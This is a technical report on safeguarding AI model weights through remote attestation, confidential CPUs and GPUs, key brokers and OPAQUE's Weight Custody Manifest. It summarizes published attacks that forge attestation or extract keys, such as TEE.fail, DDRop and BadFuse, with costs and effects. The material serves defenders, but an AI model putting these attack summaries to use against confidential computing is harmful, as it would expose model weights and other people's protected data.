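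8. It compares the measurements with a list of expected values.
9. The developer's key service receives the verdict and grants or refuses the request.

The measurements are still necessary when the server checks signatures at boot. An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and only the measurement shows that the server is running it.

Many machines keep measurements in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a measurement, the hardware appends it to the register's current value and stores the digest of the result. If the register holds 7f and the kernel's digest is a2, the new value is the digest of 7fa2. A malicious kernel can add more entries, but it can't find one that produces the value of an untampered boot.

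The nonce prevents replay, in which an operator saves a report from a boot of the approved software, installs altered software, and sends the old report. An operator could also put an ordinary machine in front of a genuine one and forward the genuine machine's report. To guard against this, a program inside the TEE generates a key pair, and the chip includes the public key in the signed report. The developer then encrypts everything it sends to that key, so the machine in front can't read it.

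According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the certificate chain on Nvidia's H100 has five certificates, two from the GPU and three from its driver. An attacker who altered the driver could supply a complete fake chain, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

The developer has to decide whether the verifier should accept a machine when the chip maker's revocation service doesn't respond. If it accepts, an attacker with a revoked chip can get past the check by blocking the query. If it refuses, an outage at the chip maker prevents new servers from starting. Refusing seems right for model weights, since servers that are already running will keep working and a theft can't be undone.

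All of this assumes that nobody has extracted the signing key from the chip.

### Background checks and passports

The IETF's 2023 architecture for attestation, RFC 9334, defines several roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One program may fill several roles.

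RFC 9334 also describes two ways to route the messages. In the background-check pattern, the relying party receives the machine's evidence and forwards it to a verifier to judge. In the passport pattern, the machine first sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed verdict, which it can show to any relying party that trusts the verifier.

The AI company Cohere uses both patterns in a hosted service whose models run in confidential virtual machines. Its customers need the assurance before they send private data, just as a developer needs it before sending a model key.

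| Role | Loading the example model | Cohere on AMD | Cohere on Intel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Partner's server | Cohere's virtual machine and GPU | Cohere's virtual machine and GPU |
| Verifier | Developer's checking program | Customer's proxy, with Nvidia's service for the GPU | Intel Trust Authority |
| Relying party | Developer's key service | Customer's proxy | Customer's proxy |
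| Endorser | Makers of the CPU and GPU | AMD and Nvidia | Intel and Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Developer for its software, chip makers for firmware | Cohere, and Nvidia for the GPU | Cohere, and Nvidia for the GPU |

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the AMD version as a background check. The customer runs a small proxy program that sends a new nonce each time it needs the service's encryption key. The proxy checks the CPU's evidence itself against AMD's certificates. It uses Nvidia's attestation service for the GPU and checks Nvidia's signature on the response.

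On Intel hardware, the virtual machine sends its evidence to the Intel Trust Authority service. If the evidence matches the approved policy, Intel issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the measurements, and the link between the token and the encryption key.

Passports are convenient when many parties want to check the same machine, because each party needs to understand only one kind of token. The drawbacks are a short delay before a compromised machine is rejected and one more company to trust. If, one minute after issuing a five-minute token, Intel learns that the chip is compromised, the token remains valid for another four minutes. Intel also offers reports from its own hardware as proof that its service ran unmodified code. These reports help protect against a rogue operator at the service but not against a failure of Intel's own keys.

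A background check with the developer's own verifier seems the better choice for releasing model keys. The developer wouldn't have to let another company decide which machines pass, and the verifier would have to check only about 1,300 GPUs and their host machines even if all 100 groups serving the example model restarted at once.

*Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), treats the attestation service and the relying party as separate stages. The attestation service establishes what the machine is, and the relying party applies the rules about what such a machine may have.

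### When the list of expected values is out of date

The developer computes the expected values for its own software when building it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file. The partner can then build the software too and confirm that the digest on the list belongs to the code it has read. Without this check, whoever controls the build could add a function that copies out the weights, and the altered program would still match the list.

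The list needs a new entry for every change to the software, including harmless ones. Suppose the partner installs a routine update with a new kernel and GPU driver, and nobody tells the developer. The digests here are invented and shortened.

| Component | Source of the expected value | Expected | Reported after the update | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boot firmware | Developer's list | 41d0 | 41d0 | Match |
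| Kernel | Developer's list | 9be2 | c7f5 | No match |
| Loading program | Developer's list | 5a18 | 5a18 | Match |
| GPU driver | Nvidia's list for the reported version | e6b1 | e6b1 | Match |

The server fails attestation, and the partner's operator sees a machine that boots normally and passes its hardware tests but never receives a key. With Cohere's service, the customer's proxy would refuse the connection if the server used AMD hardware, and Intel would issue no token if it used Intel hardware. An intruder who had altered the kernel would cause the same refusal, so the operator can't tell from it whether the cause is a break-in or a clerical error.

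The problem can also appear gradually. If the partner updates ten of the 100 groups each night, only ten are missing the next morning. The other 90 still have the weights in memory and keep serving customers until the partner updates them.

Finding the cause takes some work when a register combines many digests into one value. The server can help by sending a log of the individual digests. The verifier recomputes the register from the log to check that the log is complete, then looks for entries that aren't on the list, which here would be the kernel.

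To avoid the outage, the developer should add the new values before the update and accept both versions until it is complete. The partner updates a few machines, confirms that they pass, and updates the rest. The developer then deletes the old values. People easily forget this last step because nothing breaks without it, but as long as the old values are accepted, an attacker can reinstall the old kernel and use any flaw that the update fixed.

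By design, the verifier for an Nvidia GPU reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report and downloads Nvidia's signed list for those versions. A new driver therefore passes without any work by the developer, but an old one can pass too, so the developer needs a separate rule that sets the oldest version it will accept.

VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestations. The figure doesn't separate stale lists of accepted digests from other difficulties, but stale lists must be a common problem, since any update can make a list stale. The quick fix during an outage is to accept any value for the component that fails, and an attacker who can add one digest to the list doesn't have to defeat any hardware. Changes to the list should therefore need two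 approvers, as access to the weights does.

### Joining a CPU to a GPU

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are trusted execution environments that protect a whole virtual machine, but only on the CPU and in its memory. The model runs on GPUs connected over PCIe, and the host's operator can tap that connection.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to extend the protection to the accelerator. In the cleanest design, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the CPU passes along encrypted data. Another design uses one TEE on the CPU and one on the accelerator, with an encrypted channel between them. A third attaches an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's TEE and relies on the CPU to keep other programs from accessing the accelerator. They call this third approach "not airtight" because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

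Nvidia uses two TEEs. On the H100, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The weights then reach the GPU in four stages:

1. The virtual machine decrypts them with the model key.
2. It encrypts them again with one of the shared keys.
3. It puts the result in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
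4. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it into protected memory.

The weights are therefore in plaintext inside the CPU's TEE before they reach the GPU, so the developer has to attest both chips.

The GPU also has a firewall against the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from IBM and Ohio State University, tested it by reading all 4.2 million positions in the address range through which a host controls an H100. With protection off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error. With protection on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. Nvidia hasn't published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining 1,042 are harmless.

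Valid attestation reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the chips are in the same server. An operator could connect an unprotected GPU and submit a report from a genuine one elsewhere. In Nvidia's procedure, the program that checks the GPU can run inside the confidential virtual machine, where it gets the report directly from the GPU. If the virtual machine's measurements include that program, a remote verifier can use them to confirm how the GPU was checked.

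### Whether it works with several GPUs

The example model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the protection has to work across several. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that current implementations didn't support this, but in June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported measurements on eight GPUs at once.

Ansari's claim is out of date. It comes from an earlier paper, which noted that Nvidia had suggested adding the feature in its next generation of chips. Blackwell now has the feature, and Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, gained a limited version through later software.

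| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Yes, with newer firmware and drivers | Yes |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Direct GPU access to the virtual machine's memory | No, staging buffer only | Planned, staging buffer for now |

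Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for speed. GPUs that serve a model together mostly exchange intermediate results while the weights stay in place, so an eavesdropper would mainly learn about users' data. But someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle infer its weights, and a loading program that distributes the weights over NVLink would expose them directly.

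On H100s, the example model's weights fill 13 GPUs, so they need two eight-GPU machines and a network between them. On Blackwell, they fit in a single machine because eight B200s have 1,464 GB of usable memory. Encryption covers every link inside that machine.

Ansari's broader point about scale still holds, because training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators and the benchmark covers only one machine. With protection on, GPUs in different machines can't exchange data directly and have to send it through both CPUs. The benchmark didn't measure the overhead this adds. In the conference talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan lists efficient attestation and secure connections for clusters among the problems that need more work from security experts.

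### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports running each workload twice on one server with Intel processors and eight B200s. The two runs used the same disks, model files and GPUs, and differed only in whether confidential computing was on.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
| --- | --- |
| One GPU, unmodified serving software, 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
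| One GPU, patched software, 72-billion-parameter model | Median 1.2% fewer, 6.5% at worst |
| Eight GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% fewer |
| Four GPUs, same model and answers | About 1.5% fewer |
| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% fewer |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% more time, 24% in one test with 8-bit numbers |

Calculations run at almost full speed with protection on. The slowdown comes from communication, and the largest delay is a software problem. A server normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but with protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy. The patched software moves the copy to a separate thread. In one test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. The first two rows of the table somewhat overstate the patch's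 effect, because the larger model takes longer per token and a fixed delay therefore slows it proportionally less.

With protection on, each instruction from the CPU to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the CPU recorded them all and submitted them as one instruction, protection added only 4%. The 12-microsecond delay explains about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added when the instructions were sent separately, so the delay per instruction is sometimes longer. The paper describes 12 microseconds as a minimum and reports 31 on an eight-GPU setup.

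Encrypting NVLink reduces its bandwidth by 10–18%, and software can't recover the loss. GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so a long answer spreads the delay over more tokens. During training, GPUs exchange a lot of data throughout, so encryption slows training more than most serving.

Loading the weights is much slower with protection. In different tests, the protected connection to a GPU ran at 3.5 and about 10 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of the example model in parallel, loading takes roughly 13 to 36 seconds instead of 2.4, which hardly matters for a service that runs for days.

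For the example service, a 3% loss means adding about three groups of GPUs to the existing 100. A 35% loss means adding about 54, which many companies would refuse to pay for. So whether the protection is affordable depends mostly on the serving software.

The small figures should be read with some caution. Two single runs at the same setting gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The 3% figure is more reliable because it rests on two sessions, each with five runs with protection and five without. The authors work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from a low number. They also didn't measure how long attestation or starting a confidential virtual machine takes, and their largest model had 397 billion parameters, well under half the size of the example model.

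### Weaknesses in Nvidia's design

The benchmark assumed the hardware was secure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested part of that assumption by tracing six routes data takes between a protected virtual machine and a single H100.

Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands the driver sends to the GPU's control processor, but not the headers around them. Someone who controls the host can watch the pattern of commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. Large transfers on another route take measurably longer than small ones, which reveals their size. When the driver wipes GPU memory, the signal that the wipe is finished is unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it, which could matter if the memory had contained weights.

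The study reports no recovery of weights or user data by any of these means. The weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs, so the most important question for custody is how CUDA uses its keys. The researchers could see which keys it requested but had to infer how it used them, because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the differences in timing.

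A flaw in the CPU can be worse than any of these, because an attacker who uses it to break into the virtual machine also gets past the GPU's protection. The virtual machine holds the keys to the GPU's encrypted channel and has full authority to configure the GPU.

Thiergart and colleagues identify this dependence as one of the gaps in current accelerators. Their SL5 draft calls for an accelerator that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the host.

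| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Nvidia's current chips |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in identity key and attestation | Present |
| Accelerator can deny the host access to its memory on its own | Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Encrypted connections between accelerators | Present on Blackwell within one machine, absent from Hopper's NVLink |
| Only authorized code runs | Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE for the check |
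| Resistance to tampering with cores and memory | Outside the vendors' threat models |

Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a possible answer to composition attacks. Its accelerator controls access to its own memory and attests the order of its tasks, so nobody has to trust the CPU. Ascend-CC resembles the design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. Developers cannot add it to chips they have already bought.

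The missing tamper resistance already matters at SL4. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's requirements, confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 must include protection against physical attacks. Even if the developer knows exactly what software a partner's server started, the partner's staff can still open the case and reach the hardware.

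## Physical and side-channel attacks on attested hardware

A TEE encrypts what it writes to memory, but the memory chips sit on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, so anyone who opens the case can reach the connections between them and the processor. According to earlier research, the equipment needed to monitor those connections cost about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) monitored them for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

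### From BadRAM to DDRop

The 2024 BadRAM attack exploited the way memory modules report their size and gave the attacker access to protected memory. According to KU Leuven, where part of the team works, Intel and AMD have since fixed the vulnerability in software.

The later physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard. In autumn 2025, an American team published WireTap and a European team published Battering RAM within days of each other (Kaspersky, *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*). Both attacks work on DDR4, an older generation of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts WireTap's cost at about $1,000 and Battering RAM's at under $50. A few weeks later, TEE.fail showed that newer servers with DDR5 memory were vulnerable too. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026)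 described a much smaller and cheaper device for DDR5.

The table also includes two attacks that use only software, BadFuse and Fabricked. SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Cost of parts | What the attacker got | GPU attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | A memory module, in some cases through software | No interposer needed | Access to protected memory | No effect shown |
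| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Brief physical access and control of the host | Under $50 | SGX memory in plaintext, false SEV-SNP attestation | No effect shown |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical access | About $1,000 | Forged reports that pass as genuine | No effect shown |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Passed without any protection |
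| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host | $159 | On TDX, memory contents and forged measurements | No effect shown |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | None | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys | No effect shown |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Memory contents and forged reports | No effect shown |

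The DDRop figure excludes research and assembly. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their board designs and firmware, so the next attacker can skip much of the research. The price of equipment no longer keeps many attackers out. Attackers still need physical access to the machine and usually control of its operating system, but a dishonest operator already has both. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives the time for TEE.fail as three minutes.

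These are research demonstrations, and none involved stealing a frontier model. They still matter for weights because, on Nvidia's current systems, both the model key and the plaintext weights pass through the CPU's protected memory on the way to the GPU.

The TEE.fail attack bypassed Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's part and used a genuine GPU report from a different computer. A chat interface for a language model and a tool for hosting programming notebooks then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. An attacker could presumably do the same with CPU reports forged in other ways.

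The DDRop attack makes a server keep using old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, an attacker can use it to read another customer's protected virtual machine without changing that machine's attestation status. The attacker can also start an altered virtual machine and have the processor sign a report with the measurements of an approved one. A stronger TDX memory protection mode blocks the first attack but not the second. If a developer releases model keys based on attestation, the second attack is enough to steal the model. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

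### Attacks that need no physical access

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates BadFuse, an attack that extracts a secret called the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker has to control the host and replace its firmware, which a cloud operator can do remotely.

AMD derives a chip's attestation keys from the root seed in a way that should prevent old firmware from being passed off as new firmware. Security versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip hashes the seed 255 times for version 0, 254 times for version 1, and so on, and gives the firmware only the result. Firmware at version 10 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 9, but it can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 11.

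Anyone who has the root seed can compute the values for every firmware version. A Milan server running old, flawed firmware can then produce a valid attestation report that lists the latest version. No later update can make that chip's seed secret again.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP, which can read and change a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. *BreakFAST* (2026) describes a related attack that makes AMD's security processor misuse its privileges. Shen and Qin report that AMD has responded to several firmware flaws with updates that raise the security version. A developer can refuse machines that report an older version, but the reported version is no longer reliable on Milan processors, so the safest response is to refuse those processors altogether.

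### Side channels

Researchers have built tools that let a malicious host trace side channels in protected virtual machines, such as the order in which a program reads memory. TDXRay does this for Intel's TDX and SNPeek for AMD's SEV-SNP.

Such traces probably reveal little about weights, because the order in which a model reads them hardly depends on their values, and most of the reading happens on the GPU. The 32-byte model key is a better target, because software on the CPU handles it and carelessly written code may behave differently for different keys. In its response to the research, AMD's *TDXRay* recommends constant-time code, which does the same work in the same order whatever the secret is.

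Constant-time code isn't enough against someone who can watch the memory connection. These servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and an observer can tell when a value repeats. AMD's *SNPeek* says that Zen 5, a recent processor generation, can hide this ciphertext from the host's software. Chuang and colleagues instead read it from the memory connection and recovered signing keys from a constant-time program on a Zen 5 machine.

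Ciphertext can also reveal weights directly. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, the 2024 attack HyperTheft extracted model weights this way. However, the evidence for stealing keys is stronger.

### Why a stolen attestation key is the worst case

To steal weights from memory, an attacker has to compromise a machine that has loaded them, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't need access to such a machine. The attacker can buy a server of an approved type, spend months extracting its key in private, and then use the key to make an ordinary computer look like a protected one.

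Suppose the attacker has an encrypted backup of the example model and asks the developer for the model key. The developer's verifier runs its usual checks on the forged report.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Nonce | Correct, because the attacker copied it into the report |
| Signature | Valid, because the attacker signed with a genuine key |
| Certificates | Valid, because they lead to the chip maker's root certificate |
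| Revocation | Clear, because nobody knows about the theft |
| Measurements | Correct, because the attacker copied the approved values, which needn't be secret |

The developer encrypts the model key to the public key in the report, but here the attacker has the matching private key. The attacker can therefore decrypt the model key, and the developer's logs show an ordinary successful attestation.

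Chuang and colleagues extracted the key of an Intel-signed program that Intel's attestation for SGX and TDX depends on. Anyone with this key can forge reports for both. The key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted, so accepting only updated machines would not have helped.

Gloria Z (2026) adds in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can certify a new key can forge reports, as a thief could, but without having a chip. In principle this includes the chip maker and any government that can coerce it.

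DDRop forges attestation reports without stealing a key. A genuine processor signs false measurements, and the reports also pass verification. But the attacker has to keep using the compromised server, so the developer can end the attack by excluding that machine if it can identify it.

### What the chip makers say

Intel and AMD acknowledge the findings but place these physical attacks outside their threat models, which define the attacks a product should withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigations in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which responds to a report from the Battering RAM team, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which responds to TEE.fail. SC Media reports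 that both companies gave the same answer on DDRop.

AMD does sometimes fix problems that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD put this attack outside its threat model too, but released updates as an extra layer of defence, which it could do because the flaw was fixable in firmware.

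The memory attacks are different because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption through microcode, the updatable part of a processor's instructions. A real fix needs new processors that produce different ciphertext each time they encrypt the same data and detect when memory returns old data.

Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger protection of this kind but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up some of the protection to support 1 TB on servers. The example model's weights are almost 2,000 times the old limit, so the old design can't be used for them. Chuang and colleagues say that combining strong protection with large memory needs more research.

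BadFuse also exposed a hardware problem. Shen and Qin want designers to protect the stored root seed from changes after manufacture, and they also want stricter auditing of the chip's permanent start-up code. Neither measure will help Milan chips already in use.

The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers or other tenants. It suits a developer much less if it sends its weights to a partner and wants protection from the partner's staff. It also means a developer can't reach RAND's SL4 with these processors alone.

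### Protection in three settings

Until new processors arrive, the developer has to control who can touch its machines and which machines can receive a model key.

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What it can't repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site controls, such as cages, cameras and escorts | A quick visit to install an interposer | Software attacks, dishonest staff with permission to enter |
| Tamper detection, such as seals, case alarms and inspections | An interposer staying in place unnoticed | Theft before anyone responds |
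| A list of known machines | Use of a key from any other machine | Theft of a key from a machine on the list |
| Location checks | Use of approved chips outside approved buildings | A dishonest operator inside the building |
| Revocation | Further use of a key after someone reports its theft | Model keys already released, thefts nobody has noticed |

**The developer's own building.** Site controls and a list of known machines work best here. If the example service runs on H100s, the list has 200 entries, two machines for each group of GPUs. A key from a second-hand server is useless because that server isn't on the list, so the attacker has to get at one of the 200 machines in a guarded room. Each AMD processor has a unique chip ID that the developer can record in the list.

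An attacker could alter memory modules before delivery, so the developer should inspect them on arrival and after every repair. The developer can't count on a slowdown to reveal tampering, because DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow it down. A trusted technician could still install a device, so anyone who opens a machine should have a second person with them.

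In this setting the TEE mainly protects against remote intruders and against administrators who can't enter the room. It protects well against both as long as the developer avoids processors vulnerable to known software attacks.

In a rented cloud, the provider's technicians can reach the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention law enforcement, which may be able to compel access. According to Chuang and colleagues, TEE users have begun to check that a chip is in a secure cloud facility. Several blockchain projects are also building lists of individual approved processors.

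A list is practical if the developer rents the same machines for months, but much less so if the provider keeps moving the service between thousands of servers. Both measures also depend on the provider's honesty about where its machines are and who can reach them, although attestation was partly meant to remove that dependence. They are still worth having because they narrow the set of possible attackers from anyone in the world who can extract a key from an approved type of processor to mainly one company's staff and the governments that can compel that company. That is probably acceptable for most commercial models, but not for one that a state would go to great lengths to steal.

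When the hardware is on a customer's premises, the customer runs the site controls, so they don't protect the developer from the customer. A list of known machines excludes outsiders, but the customer holds every machine on it and can tamper with one for as long as it likes. Gloria Z makes a similar point about international treaties, where the inspected party owns the chips. She says cameras and cages deter physical attacks in normal cases, but calls extracting keys through memory connections "relatively low-hanging fruit" in the treaty case.

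A sealed enclosure that erased its keys when opened would help, though the customer would have unlimited time to look for a way around it. Revocation helps only if the developer finds out about the theft, and a customer that stole the weights would have good reason to hide it. For now, attestation on a customer's premises can help protect the weights from hackers who attack the customer, but not from a determined customer. A developer should send a model to a customer's premises only if it could accept that customer having a readable copy.

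## Releasing the model key to an attested machine

Once a developer has accepted a machine's hardware and location, it still has to get a 32-byte model key into that machine without anyone reading the key on the way. A service called a key broker does this. It stores the key, or has an HSM unwrap it, and sends it only to a machine whose attestation meets a policy. The encrypted weights can travel by any route and arrive weeks earlier, because nobody can use them without the key.

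### From request to readable weights

Suppose a partner's server starts up with the encrypted example model on its disk. The release takes seven steps:

1. A program inside the server's TEE asks the broker for the key to model 7c1e.
2. The broker sends back a challenge, which is a nonce that it will accept only once and only for a short time.
3. The program generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in the TEE's memory.
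4. It asks the processor for an attestation report that covers the challenge and the temporary public key. AMD's and Intel's reports have room for 64 bytes of the program's choosing, so the program supplies a digest of the two values. It adds a GPU report if the policy requires one.
5. The broker runs the usual checks on signatures, certificates and measurements. It also confirms that it issued the challenge and that no machine has used it before.
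6. The broker encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it, a step known as sealing. It sends the result and logs the release.
7. The program recovers the model key and uses it to decrypt the weights inside the TEE.

Diffie-Hellman key agreement is a common way to do the sealing. In a toy version, both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The program picks the secret 7 and computes the remainder when 5<sup>7</sup> is divided by 23, which is 17. This is its public key. The broker picks the secret 3, which gives the public key 10 in the same way. It then computes 17<sup>3</sup>, which leaves the remainder 14 when divided by 23, and uses 14 to encrypt the model key. It sends the encrypted model key to the program along with 10. The program computes 10<sup>7</sup>, which also leaves 14, and uses that to decrypt the model key. An eavesdropper sees 17 and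 10 but needs one of the secrets to get 14. Finding a secret is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with the numbers that real systems use.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, part of a reference design for running confidential models on customers' premises, also requires the system to withhold the key if any evidence, expected value or policy fails to match. The system must log each key release without recording keys, weights or users' data.

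### The relay attack

The temporary public key in step 4 is there to stop a relay attack, in which an ordinary computer passes off a genuine server's report as its own. The table shows what happens with and without the public key.

| Attacker's action | Report covers only the challenge | Report also covers a public key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the broker for the model key | Gets challenge 5831 | Gets challenge 5831 |
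| Forwards the challenge to the genuine server | Gets a genuine report containing 5831 | Gets a genuine report containing 5831 and the server's public key |
| Sends the report to the broker | Passes every check | Passes every check |
| Receives the broker's reply | Has the model key in readable form | Has a sealed key that only the genuine server can open |

The challenge alone doesn't stop the attack, because the report is fresh. Nor does an encrypted connection to the broker, because it ends at the attacker's computer. If the report contains the public key, the attacker can't substitute its own without invalidating the processor's signature.

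The challenge is still needed to prevent replay. Without it, an attacker who had extracted a server's temporary private key could resend the old report and decrypt the reply, even after the partner had repaired the server.

This defence has a weak point inside the TEE, because any program in the virtual machine can have the processor put any 64 bytes into a report. An administrator who can open a command line there could request a report for their own key pair, and the boot measurements would still be correct. To prevent this, NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* disables interactive login in the approved image and requires separate approval for any emergency access.

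### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for this kind of release that has not yet reached version 1.0. The fullest account is the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer. OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the idea. In June it announced a platform for running AI in confidential hardware (OPAQUE, 2026), and in July it joined the foundation.

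A WCM manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the accepted measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence the machine must supply. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. It can also refer to an OMS signature, which connects it to the developer's other records of the model.

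Because both parties sign, neither can add an accepted measurement alone. But if one of the custodian's administrators can alter the broker's software, they can make it release the key regardless of the manifest. A developer who worries about this can wrap the model key twice and keep control of one of the outer keys.

The broker has to store the identity of the approved manifest in advance and reject all others, as WCM's public example does. Checking for valid signatures isn't enough, because an attacker could generate two key pairs, write a manifest that allows a malicious program, and sign that manifest as both "builder" and "custodian". An old manifest is also dangerous, because its signatures remain valid after the developer has withdrawn one of its measurements.

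### One refused release

Suppose the serving program starts slowly, so an engineer at the partner company installs a newer version on one of the 100 groups of GPUs, and nobody tells the developer. The measurements here are invented.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:10 | The engineer restarts the group with the new program. |
| 02:14 | The group requests the model key, receives a challenge and returns its evidence. |
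| 02:14 | The broker finds the signatures, certificates and challenge in order. The program's measurement is d3f7, but the manifest accepts only 5a18. The broker refuses and logs the reason. |
| 02:15 | The group tries again with a new challenge and gets the same answer. |
| 09:30 | The developer reads the log and asks the partner what changed. |
| 11:00 | The developer reviews the new program and finds a crash reporter that saves the contents of memory to disk. |
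| 15:00 | The partner builds a version without the crash reporter. Its measurement is 8e04. |
| Next day | Builder and custodian sign a manifest that accepts 5a18 and 8e04. The custodian stores its identity in the broker, and the group gets the key. |

Retrying attestation can't help, because a new challenge doesn't change the machine's measurement. The service runs at 99% of its capacity for about a day. The engineer meant no harm, but the first crash would have written plaintext weights to an ordinary disk.

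Anyone can run a small version of this decision on a laptop. When Siddique ran the demonstration with version 0.28.2 of the WCM software, the broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for the changed measurement, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". Both requests used made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and the demonstration loaded no weights.

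### What the tests cover

WCM comes with 91 test cases, and the software passed all of them in Siddique's run. The tests cover manifest signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the suite has four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases.

These tests check the program's logic. The CPU reports chain to certificates made for the test, not to Intel's or AMD's, and the suite omits cryptographic checks of GPU evidence. All 91 cases could therefore pass even if the code that reads a real H100 report had a bug. The Agentic AI Foundation article describes the run as a self-test, not an independent certification.

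According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company says two independent builds of the software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which would help outsiders confirm that the program matches its source code. Even if the company's claims are correct, they show that the exchange works on real hardware, not that it withstands attack.

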